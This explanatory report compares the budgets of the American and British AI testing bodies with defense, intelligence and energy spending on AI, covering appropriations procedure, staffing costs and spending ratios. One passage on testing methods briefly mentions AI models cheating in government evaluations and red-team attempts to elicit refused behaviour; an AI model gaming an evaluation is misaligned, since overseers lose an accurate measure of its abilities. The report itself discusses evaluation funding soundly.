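# Funding of Civilian AI Safety Institutes Compared with Defense AI Budgets

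## The testing bodies and how their budgets are set

The United States and the United Kingdom each run a small civilian office that tests advanced AI models. The American office, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and its budget papers use the abbreviation CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The British office, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Neither office is a regulator, and both rely on companies' cooperation to test models that the companies keep on their own servers. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press story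 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

Defense, intelligence and energy departments spend far more on AI than the testing bodies do, mostly to buy and use it. The gap has led to a dispute over how to give testing a budget that can survive a change of government, priorities or leadership without being ended or cut sharply. Some people think that lawmakers pay reliably only for national security, so governments should fund testing under that heading. Others want a civilian body with its own founding law and income, because whoever supplies security money may also decide what the testers examine and publish. CAISI already faces a version of this dispute. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were asked in autumn 2026 to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would politicize the center's findings, while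 others thought the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

### What the testers do

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do and how it can fail or be misused. Testers typically give the model and other models the same tasks, with answers they can check, and compare the scores. They also try to make the model do things its developer trained it to refuse.

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is typical. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI finished testing on July 8 and published the 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight system at the time of its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February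 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed comparable American models by about six months overall and four in hacking, which can help officials decide how fast to patch government networks. Results on safeguards and security were mixed.

Other tests cover a single danger. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing models) made with CAISI. It is meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The two governments also test models together, and in July 2026 they found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability, according to UK AISI.

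The testing methods are still unsettled. AISI wrote that same month about models cheating in its evaluations, and CAISI has discussed the same problem on its research blog. CAISI is also accepting public comments until February 22, 2027 on a NIST draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI's help.

Governments want their own testers because AI companies, though they know their models best, have money at stake in a launch and therefore a reason to judge those models favorably. The Associated Press story compares AI with cars. The US highway safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, so buyers need not rely on the manufacturer's word. The comparison is limited because CAISI works through voluntary agreements and can't order a company to fix anything.

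Governments also know things that companies don't, including much of what is needed to judge whether a chatbot's advice on a nerve agent would work. Microsoft makes the same argument in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, a post about its agreements with both bodies, though it has an interest in good relations with the people who test its products. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified. It works on methods and tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

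The U.S. government also needs information about foreign models, whose makers have little reason to volunteer for American tests, and about the AI products it buys. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI.

Testing is only part of each body's job. AISI also funds outside research. Its first fund under its present name, worth £5 million, offered grants of up to £200,000 (UK government, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, March 2025). CAISI also has a commercial and diplomatic role. Its tasks include resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and in March NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the US economy first among the center's five focus areas.

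### How the names changed

In spring 2023 the British government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon led by the investor Ian Hogarth. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and it became the AI Safety Institute in November. That same month, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the US Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unsigned wiki page, also dates the American institute to November 2023.

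The British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" on February 14, 2025, according to its website. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The initials stayed the same, and "AISI" in documents from 2024 can mean either country's institute.

The United States followed on June 3, 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI and stay within NIST (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that American AI would remain "secure to our national security standards". Whether the two security labels brought in money or changed what the bodies test is a separate question.

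On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The legal definition did not change, and old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The exact date of the renaming is unclear, but Reuters was using the new name by October 12, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

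NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's 2027 budget papers came out before the name change and use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

### One dollar's trip through Congress

Congress funds CAISI one year at a time. The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on October 1, 2026.

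NIST starts planning CAISI's budget more than a year before anyone can spend the money. NIST sends its figures to the Commerce Department, Commerce sends a request to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and the president sends Congress a budget request for the whole government. *NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 presentation by NIST's budget and policy planning directors, Thomas Gates and Christopher Szakal, describes this calendar. The FY2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million.

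A budget request does not provide an agency with money, and Congress often disregards it. The same request would have ended the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million NIST program that helps smaller manufacturers, but the House version restored its full funding.

The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each write their own bill, and the amounts can differ widely. For the National Science Foundation, which is funded through the same bill as CAISI, the president requested about $3.96 billion for FY2027, the House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate committee about $8.83 billion, compared with $8.75 billion the year before. These figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. Once negotiators agree on one text, both chambers pass it and the president signs it, the money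 becomes an enacted appropriation, meaning that Congress has provided it by law.

The law gives NIST one sum for its research account. Congress gives instructions for dividing that sum in an accompanying statement, known as report language. Agencies usually follow these instructions, even though they generally lack the force of law, because the same committees write next year's bill. For CAISI, the FY2026 instruction was "up to $10 million", which sets no minimum, so NIST could spend less on the center without defying Congress. After the president signs the act, the executive branch reviews the agency's plan for spending the money.

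The total budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is a poor guide to CAISI's funding. NIST's enacted budget rose from $1,157 million in FY2025 to $1,847 million in FY2026, but $663 million of the new total went to projects that members of Congress had picked, many of them for their own districts. Funding for NIST's laboratory programs, which include CAISI, fell from $857 million to $844 million. The FY2027 request would cut it again, to $729 million, while adding $17 million for CAISI. The other laboratory programs would lose roughly $130 million, so CAISI's increase would have to overcome objections from elsewhere in NIST.

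An authorization, unlike an appropriation, creates a body or program and may set a funding ceiling, but it provides no money. The Commerce Department created CAISI administratively, without an authorization. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill passed, appropriators would still have to provide the money.

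Congress seldom finishes its spending bills by October 1, when the fiscal year begins, so it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at about last year's level. Without one, agencies shut down, as much of the government did for 43 days in autumn 2025. The FY2027 stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, and Congress had not settled the final figures by mid-November. An agency that expects to grow, such as CAISI, loses the most under a stopgap because it can't spend an increase that Congress hasn't yet approved.

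CAISI's money comes from the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, one of twelve annual appropriations bills, while the Pentagon has a separate one. The Appropriations Committees split the total among twelve subcommittees, and each then writes a bill within its share. CAISI therefore competes for money with NASA, the FBI and the census, and savings from a canceled drone program would normally stay in the defense bill. Congress would have to make any direct trade between the two bills when the committees set the shares, and $10 million is too small to draw attention at that stage. Moving AI testing into the defense bill would give it different competitors and place it in a much larger budget.

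### Reconciliation money

Some defense funding bypasses the annual bills. Under a procedure called reconciliation, Congress can pass a separate budget bill with a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation in practice needs 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans used it in July 2025 to give the Pentagon about $150 billion, available over several years. The Pentagon calls this funding "mandatory" to distinguish it from the "discretionary" money in the annual bills.

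Budget comparisons can mislead if they don't separate annual appropriations from reconciliation money, because a program's budget can appear to double in a year when most of the increase is a single payment from a reconciliation bill. A party that controls both chambers and the White House can provide that money without the other party's votes, but the next Congress doesn't have to repeat it. If it doesn't, the program shrinks unless the annual bill replaces the money. Priorities can also move between the two kinds of bill. In November 2026, Senate appropriators released a $1.1 trillion Pentagon bill that included reconciliation priorities, according to a Breaking Defense report linked by the Stand Up for Science Foundation.

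Gates and Szakal use "Reconciliation" in a different sense when they list it among the steps left for NIST's FY2027 budget. There it means only merging the House and Senate versions of the ordinary bill.

### The British route

In Britain, the Treasury's Spending Review sets each department's total budget for several years at a time. The June 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to March 2029 and investment budgets up to March 2030. DSIT then divides its total among its programs, including AISI. Parliament still votes on the money every year, but the House of Commons can't raise the government's figures and almost never cuts them. AISI therefore doesn't have to wait each year for two chambers to agree on its funding or pass a stopgap law.

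Ministers can also shift money within DSIT without a vote on AISI itself. A new government can drop its predecessor's plans. In August 2024, four weeks after taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, saying that nobody had budgeted for them. A multi-year settlement may not run its full term either. The government planned its next Spending Review for 2027, which would reopen DSIT's budget, including AISI's share, before the current settlement ends.

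## What CAISI and the AI Security Institute receive

AISI has a published budget plan that runs to March 2030, while CAISI has an instruction from Congress covering one year and a request that Congress hasn't yet answered. Working out CAISI's budget requires combining several slightly inconsistent documents.

### CAISI's money, year by year

The American institute began a month into FY2024, too late to be included in the president's budget request for that year. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in the FY2024 spending act, which passed in March 2024. Congress never finished the annual spending bill for FY2025 and instead funded the government with a stopgap bill for the whole year.

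CAISI is part of NIST's wider AI program, whose budget is easier to follow. The rest of the program does measurement research and writes guidelines, benchmarks and standards. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the program at $51.0 million in FY2025 and $56.0 million in FY2026, with a request for $73.0 million in FY2027. NIST obligated (legally committed) only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million in FY2025. For FY2026 it planned to obligate $70.0 million, $14 million more than Congress provided, by drawing on money left over from earlier years.

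President Trump signed the FY2026 act on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes Congress's instruction that NIST spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science. CAISI's $10 million is a maximum. It is almost certainly part of the $55 million, since NIST's whole AI program, including CAISI, came to $56.0 million.

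| Fiscal year | NIST's AI program | CAISI's share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 | $51.0 million | Not itemized | Full-year stopgap |
| FY2026 | $56.0 million | Up to $10 million (NIST counts $11 million) | Law since January 23, 2026 |
| FY2027 | $73.0 million | $27 million or $28 million | Request only |

### Why the figures differ by a million

NIST puts CAISI's current budget, which it calls the center's "existing base," at $11 million. Congress allowed up to $10 million, and NIST doesn't explain the extra million. NIST adds about $16 million to the base, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal put the total at $28.0 million in their June slides.

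*Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing on the request, gives a breakdown that probably explains the two totals. NIST's AI program would grow by exactly $17.0 million, of which $16.053 million would expand CAISI. The other $0.947 million is an adjustment to the program's existing budget, mostly for rising costs such as health insurance. If NIST credited the whole adjustment to CAISI, the $10 million from Congress would become $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million. Adding the $16.053 million would then give exactly $27 million. In that case, the slides count the adjustment twice.

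CAISI may have received $11.0 million in FY2026. NIST's AI program received $1 million more than the floor Congress set, and NIST may have passed that million to the center, although this would have taken CAISI over its ceiling. In that case, the right total would be $28.0 million. The difference matters little for policy, because either way the president asked for about $17 million more than CAISI has now, which would make the center roughly two and a half times as large.

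The same documents include a different $11 million, which is the part of the *increase* that NIST would spend on rapid testing. The House Science Committee's paper mistakenly calls it a "base".

### What the increase would buy

CAISI's expansion is the only program increase in NIST's FY2027 request, which would cut quantum research by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million. Of CAISI's $16 million, about $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, to find what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The subjects include hacking, chemical and biological threats, and leading Chinese models.

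With the increase, NIST also aims for CAISI to publish 8 reports on advanced models in 2027, 10 in 2028 and 12 a year from 2029 to 2031, for a total of 54. Without it, the center would publish 4 a year in 2027 and 2028 and 5 a year from 2029 to 2031, for a total of 23. If the extra $16 million continued every year, each additional report would cost about $4 million in 2027 and $2.3 million from 2029. Those averages overstate the cost of a test, because the same staff would also work on methods, standards and agreements with companies.

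The target counts only published reports, which may make it a poor measure of CAISI's work. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. If it does not resume publishing, CAISI could test many models for other agencies and still miss its target.

People would take less than a third of the new money, as the request's own cost breakdown shows.

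| Item in the FY2027 increase | Cost |
|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $5.1 million |
| Research and development contracts | $3.0 million |
| Other contracted services | $2.7 million |
| Equipment and its maintenance | $2.2 million |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | $1.9 million |
| Grants | $0.8 million |
| Supplies, travel and other items | $0.4 million |
| Total | $16.1 million |

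Computing has no separate line item. Some of it must fall under equipment and utilities, which together come to about $4 million, and rented cloud computing could fall under contracted services. Even if half of the total for these three items went to computing, CAISI would have about $3.4 million a year in new money for it. This is one reason the center depends on companies to run large models on their own servers.

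### What the stopgap means for the increase

No FY2027 spending act for the Commerce Department had become law by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to its announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). According to Gates and Szakal's slides, that version would give NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the president requested and $118.5 million less than in FY2026. It would add $274.6 million for projects that members of Congress picked. To give CAISI its full increase within the House total, NIST would have to cut its other laboratories even further than the president proposed.

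The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on November 12, the date printed on it. The committee's accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee supports. But it also sets aside "substantial additional resources" for the 2030 census, which the Census Bureau, another Commerce agency, is preparing.

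When the stopgap expires on December 11, a fifth of the fiscal year will have passed. At $10 million a year, the center would have had about $2 million for those ten weeks, compared with more than $5 million under the request.

Hiring would suffer more than one might expect from the missing $3 million. NIST budgeted for 34 new posts but assumed that recruiting would leave them empty for the first quarter of the fiscal year, through December 31, so the money covers the equivalent of 25 full-time workers. If the final act arrives in late January, as it did for FY2026, and recruiting takes three months, the new staff would work for about five months of the fiscal year.

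CAISI may still be able to use a late increase, since NIST can carry some research money into the next year, as it did after FY2025. A full-year stopgap would be worse because, unless Congress wrote in an exception, it would keep CAISI at about its present size until October 2027, regardless of what the president requested or the two committees recommended.

### AISI's flat £60 million

In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published research and development spending plans that give AISI £66 million in 2025-26 and £60 million a year for the next four years (£240 million in total). The plans run to March 2030 because the government counts research as investment.

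The £240 million total is much larger than anything Congress has promised CAISI, but it is a cut. Keeping AISI's funding at its 2025-26 level would have required £264 million before inflation. In a footnote, DSIT describes the money as "planned activity to maintain current operations". The department doesn't explain how £60 million would maintain operations that cost £66 million the year before. Part of the £66 million may have been one-off spending.

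Prices will also rise while the budget stays flat. The table shows what £60 million would be worth in 2025-26 prices if inflation ran at 2 percent (the Bank of England's target) or 3 percent.

| Year | Cash budget | Value at 2 percent inflation | Value at 3 percent inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | £66 million | £66 million | £66 million |
| 2026-27 | £60 million | £58.8 million | £58.3 million |
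| 2027-28 | £60 million | £57.7 million | £56.6 million |
| 2028-29 | £60 million | £56.5 million | £54.9 million |
| 2029-30 | £60 million | £55.4 million | £53.3 million |

By the last year AISI would have 16 percent less buying power than in 2025-26 at the lower rate and 19 percent less at the higher one. Over the four years, the £240 million would be worth between £223 million and £228 million. A testing body may lose more, because it spends much of its budget on specialists whom AI companies also want to hire and whose pay can rise faster than prices in general.

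Of the nine lines in DSIT's plan, only AISI and Britain's contribution to European Union programs would be smaller in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. DSIT attributes the fall in the EU contribution to payments that are winding down and to an automatic correction in Britain's agreement with the EU. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, would more than double, from £184 million to £400 million, and DSIT said it would look for chances to add more. The National Measurement System, which does work similar to NIST's core measurement research, would grow from £130 million to £145 million.

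AISI could still receive a different sum. DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money between years, reallocate what a program doesn't spend and reduce investments that perform poorly. The plan also covers only research and development, so any other money from DSIT would be additional.

The Associated Press estimates that CAISI gets an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI has about $80 million a year. If Congress provided the full FY2027 request, CAISI would have about a third as much as AISI. NIST's entire AI program, at $56.0 million, is about 70 percent of the size of AISI's budget, although much of it pays for standards and measurement research, not for testing particular models.

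### How many testers $10 million pays for

In the staffing plan in the FY2027 request, NIST budgets a salary of $143,913 for an evaluation scientist in the fourth of its pay bands and $169,279 for one in the fifth. Benefits add about 37 percent, bringing the annual cost to roughly $197,000 and $232,000. If CAISI spent $10 million only on these scientists, it could employ about 50 in the fourth band or 43 in the fifth.

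The White House's science policy office is a useful check on how many people $10 million would employ, since it has no laboratories and spends most of its money on staff. It has a budget of $8.0 million and 33 full-time workers, according to the House Science Committee. At that cost per person, $10 million would employ about 41 people.

Testers also need equipment, contracts and computing. The $16 million increase would pay for 25 full-time workers at about $642,000 each, so $10 million would support about 16 people. The cost per person is unusually high in the first year because many of the posts would be empty for months. If all 34 posts were filled for the whole year and other costs stayed the same, the cost would fall to about $522,000 each, and $10 million would support 19 people. A center of that size could assign four or five people each to hacking, chemistry and biology, foreign models,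 and work with companies, but would have nobody left for standards or administration.

AISI's budget of about $80 million would support 125 to 150 people at the same cost per head. This is a rough estimate, because British salaries are generally lower and AISI gives part of its money to outside researchers. DSIT publishes AISI's total budget but not how it is split between salaries, grants and computing.

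NIST has had trouble using its funding to hire staff. Its AI program had 81 posts in FY2025 but only 67 full-time-equivalent workers. It planned 93 posts and 82 full-time equivalents for FY2026, and the FY2027 request would raise those numbers to 127 and 111. All 34 additional posts would serve the CAISI expansion.

CAISI's pay makes recruiting harder. The request assumes no general pay rise in 2027. Its 34 posts include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. The less senior hacking specialist is budgeted at $143,913, the same as a program manager. NIST's budget tables use one figure for each pay band, so actual offers could differ somewhat, but an experienced AI researcher can earn several times as much at a leading company. A larger budget would let CAISI hire more people but would not make its offers more attractive.

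### Estimates of what adequate testing would cost

There is no agreed standard for how much government testing is enough, and people who ask for more money often name no amount. On April 21, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signers sent House appropriators a letter asking Congress to go beyond the $55 million for NIST's AI work and the $10 million for CAISI, but didn't say how far. The other signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the think tank Third Way, the software company Workday and an industry association. The signers described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, although Congress had set it only as a maximum.

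The House Science Committee's draft bill (2026), which Roll Call reported on in June, would write CAISI into law and provide for a study to recommend how much funding it needs.

DSIT based its £60 million on what AISI already does, as the footnote shows, not on an estimate of need. NIST's request is closer to a costed proposal because it ties the money to named posts and a set number of reports, but NIST doesn't explain why it chose 8 reports for 2027 or 12 for 2029. Those targets may reflect what NIST thought the White House budget office would approve more than how many models should be tested.

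NIST's ratios can still give a sense of scale. To publish an evaluation every two weeks, or 26 a year, CAISI would need to produce 21 or 22 more than the 4 or 5 it expects to publish on its present budget. At $2.3 million to $4 million each, the additional evaluations would cost roughly $50 million to $90 million a year on top of the present $10 million, which would put CAISI's budget in the same range as AISI's or above it. The true figure could be lower, since testers can reuse methods and software from one model to the next. It could also be much higher if each evaluation had to include long, expensive experiments with human volunteers, or work on classified weapons information, which needs cleared staff and secure buildings.

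## What defense, intelligence and energy departments spend on AI

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has no single AI budget. Its documents give several large totals, some of which count the same money.

For FY2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. For FY2027, it requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), its office for drones and autonomous weapons. It also requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing and $58.5 billion for AI combined with command and control, the systems commanders use to follow a battle and direct their forces.

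The three FY2027 figures add up to $142.6 billion, but the $58.5 billion almost certainly includes the supercomputers. Without the double counting, the total is about $113 billion, or 8 percent of the Pentagon's request. Roughly nine-tenths of that total depends on Congress passing a new reconciliation bill.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

Most of the "AI and autonomy" money pays for vehicles. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and another $3.1 billion for defenses against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

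Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* breaks down the FY2026 request by service. The Air Force requested $789 million for uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Navy requested $361 million to update a surveillance drone and $185 million for large undersea drones. Software requests were generally smaller. The Air Force asked for $147 million for the sensors, programs and computing modules that let its aircraft run AI.

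Some figures reported as AI spending are doubtful. Defense One reported that the Army wanted $486 million for basic AI research, but that amount probably covered much more than AI. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a table of every unclassified research line, shows that the Army received $17.0 million for basic AI research in FY2026 and $525.1 million for basic research in all fields. Its three research lines with AI in their names together received $68.2 million that year. The Army requested nothing for them in FY2027, though it may have moved the work into other programs.

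The Pentagon set up DAWG in 2025 to take over from Replicator, a Biden-era program to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The group received $225.9 million in FY2026. Its FY2027 request is $1 billion in annual funding and $53.6 billion through reconciliation, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The increase appears to be the largest in one year for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

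Pentagon officials have said little about what DAWG does. Jules Hurst, who is performing the duties of Pentagon comptroller, called it a "pathfinder" that tries out companies' drones and the software for coordinating them, then gives the companies feedback. He said the military services would run many of the programs, which means much of the money would pass through DAWG to the Army, Navy and Air Force.

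The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the same $53.6 billion under the name "Drone Dominance" and divides it into five parts.

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying drones for use in the air, at sea, underwater and on land | $16.9 billion |
| Defending more than 250 sites and other targets against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying drones under attack, with leased sites, containers and transport | $13.5 billion |
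| Software and control systems that let drones work together | $4.5 billion |
| Training, personnel and exercises | $4.3 billion |

The software and control systems come closest to what most people mean by AI, and they account for 8 percent of the money. Many of the drones and interceptors will also run AI programs, but the Pentagon doesn't price those separately.

### Data centers and military software

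Of the $58.5 billion, $46.0 billion would build the "AI Arsenal", a network of government-owned data centers, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). Another $6.8 billion would put AI into military systems and office work, and $2.2 billion would pay for AI research and development. A further $2.3 billion would fund both the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets, and a network for coordinating strikes. The book doesn't itemize the remaining $1.2 billion.

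Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described three tiers of the AI Arsenal to a House subcommittee in May (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The largest centers would each draw at least 100 megawatts and train very large models on classified data. Regional centers of at least 10 megawatts would adapt models for particular commands, for example by teaching them to recognize local military equipment. Portable units of up to one megawatt would travel with troops and analyze drone footage without an outside connection.

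DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the $29.5 billion request, which would pay for data centers secure enough for intelligence secrets and the first chips and supercomputers to go in them. DefenseScoop also calls this project the AI Arsenal, so the $29.5 billion is almost certainly part of the $46.0 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports $4.2 billion for the same purpose in the Pentagon's list of equipment purchases. If those two sums don't overlap, the remaining $12.3 billion of the $46.0 billion must be in other accounts.

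Stanley testified that Maven and a companion data system had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, a campaign that began in early 2026. Maven has more than 50,000 users, and GenAI.mil, which gives military staff access to commercial AI models, has more than 1.2 million.

### Which figures overlap, and which need a reconciliation bill

The overview book also gives totals for autonomous systems and for drone defenses. Both overlap with DAWG.

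| FY2027 request | Overlap | Reconciliation money |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG, $54.6 billion | Includes the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion |
| Autonomous systems, $54.0 billion | Shares $39.2 billion with Drone Dominance | $39.2 billion |
| Drone defenses, $20.6 billion | Shares $14.4 billion with Drone Dominance | $14.4 billion |
| AI with command and control, $58.5 billion | Includes the AI Arsenal | At least $46.0 billion |
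| AI Arsenal, $46.0 billion | Part of the $58.5 billion | All |
| AI supercomputing, $29.5 billion | Almost certainly part of the AI Arsenal | All |

Bloomberg Government's figure of $75 billion for drones combines $54.0 billion for autonomous systems and $20.6 billion for drone defenses. It already includes the Drone Dominance money, so adding DAWG would count that money twice.

The Pentagon's reconciliation request has two smaller AI items: $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for projects meant to show how fast the department can adopt AI in areas such as cyber operations, intelligence reporting and maintenance. These items bring the reconciliation total for drones and AI to $102.5 billion.

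Reconciliation money accounts for nearly all of the growth in the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems. Without it, the FY2027 request would be $14.8 billion, about a tenth more than the $13.4 billion requested a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the FY2026 budget also put some defense spending in a reconciliation bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

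The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists drones and AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon requested mandatory funds. Senate appropriators already doubted in June that Congress would pass another defense reconciliation bill, according to *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026).

The annual defense bills would give DAWG much less than requested. The House version provides $1 billion (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*). The Senate version adds $3 billion and spreads the money across the military services (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). The Senate's addition is less than 6 percent of the $53.6 billion the Pentagon wanted from reconciliation.

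### Intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies publish almost nothing about their AI spending. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to disclose the total request for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA and much of the work of the other agencies. The FY2026 request was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Apart from a few unclassified items, the committee put its detailed recommendations in a classified annex.

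Nobody outside the government can therefore say whether the agencies spend more on AI than CAISI does, or by how much. If 0.1% of their budget went to AI, the total would be about $82 million, eight times CAISI's budget. The real share could be many times higher, since these agencies handle huge amounts of text, audio and imagery that AI can sort.

Some intelligence spending on AI also appears in the Pentagon's figures. The overview book describes the AI Arsenal as serving both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so part of the $46.0 billion would pay for computing that the agencies use. Adding an estimate for the agencies to the Pentagon's totals could therefore count some computers twice. Classified programs account for another $58.7 billion of the Pentagon's FY2027 research request, up from $37.2 billion, with no public breakdown by subject.

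### The Energy Department and AI for science

The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have some of the government's largest supercomputers and design its nuclear weapons. It is also a leading participant in the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to use AI in scientific research. The White House announced the mission in November 2025 without a defined budget.

In July 2026 the White House promised $5 billion for AI in science, which would pay for research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Kovac doesn't break the total down by agency or year, so the Energy Department's share is unclear.

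Kratsios also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, so much of the $5 billion is probably money taken from other research or existing spending relabeled as AI. For example, a grant for designing new battery materials could count toward the $5 billion if the researchers use machine learning, even if the agency would have made the grant anyway.

Even if every NSF grant went to AI, NSF's FY2027 request would be about $1 billion short of the $5 billion, and the other agencies would have to provide the rest.

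Kratsios's announcement doesn't show that the sum is new money, meaning that it raises an agency's total appropriation or at least pays for work the agency wasn't already doing. The Energy Department's AI spending may also overlap with the Pentagon's, because Stanley said the Pentagon was aligning its data center construction with the Genesis Mission.

### The British Ministry of Defence

Britain's defense ministry also spends far more on using AI than the country spends on testing it. Alongside its Strategic Defence Review in June 2025, the government promised more than £4 billion for drones and other autonomous systems and £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", due by 2027. The web would use AI and software to connect sensors to weapons. It alone would cost about four times the £240 million that AISI expects to receive over four years.

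As with the American figures, much of the £4 billion will buy vehicles, and the ministry hasn't said how much will go to AI. The two promises also cover different periods, so their sum isn't an annual AI budget.

### DAWG and CAISI compared

In FY2026, DAWG received $225.9 million and CAISI up to $10 million, a ratio of about 23 to 1. The FY2027 requests are $54.6 billion for DAWG and $28 million for CAISI, a ratio of about 1,950 to 1. DAWG's request is more than 240 times its FY2026 budget.

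The second ratio depends heavily on what one counts.

| What to compare with CAISI | Amount | CAISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG, FY2026 enacted | $225.9 million | $10 million | 23 to 1 |
| DAWG, whole FY2027 request | $54.6 billion | $28 million | 1,950 to 1 |
| DAWG, FY2027 annual money only | $1 billion | $28 million | 36 to 1 |
| Software that lets drones work together, FY2027 request | $4.5 billion | $28 million | 160 to 1 |

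If reconciliation fails and Congress provides the rest of both requests, the ratio would be 36 to 1, not much higher than in FY2026. The Pentagon describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment, while CAISI's request is for one year. Hurst said reconciliation money gives the department more freedom over when to commit it. If the Pentagon spread the $53.6 billion evenly over five years, DAWG would have about $11.7 billion in the first year, roughly 420 times CAISI's request.

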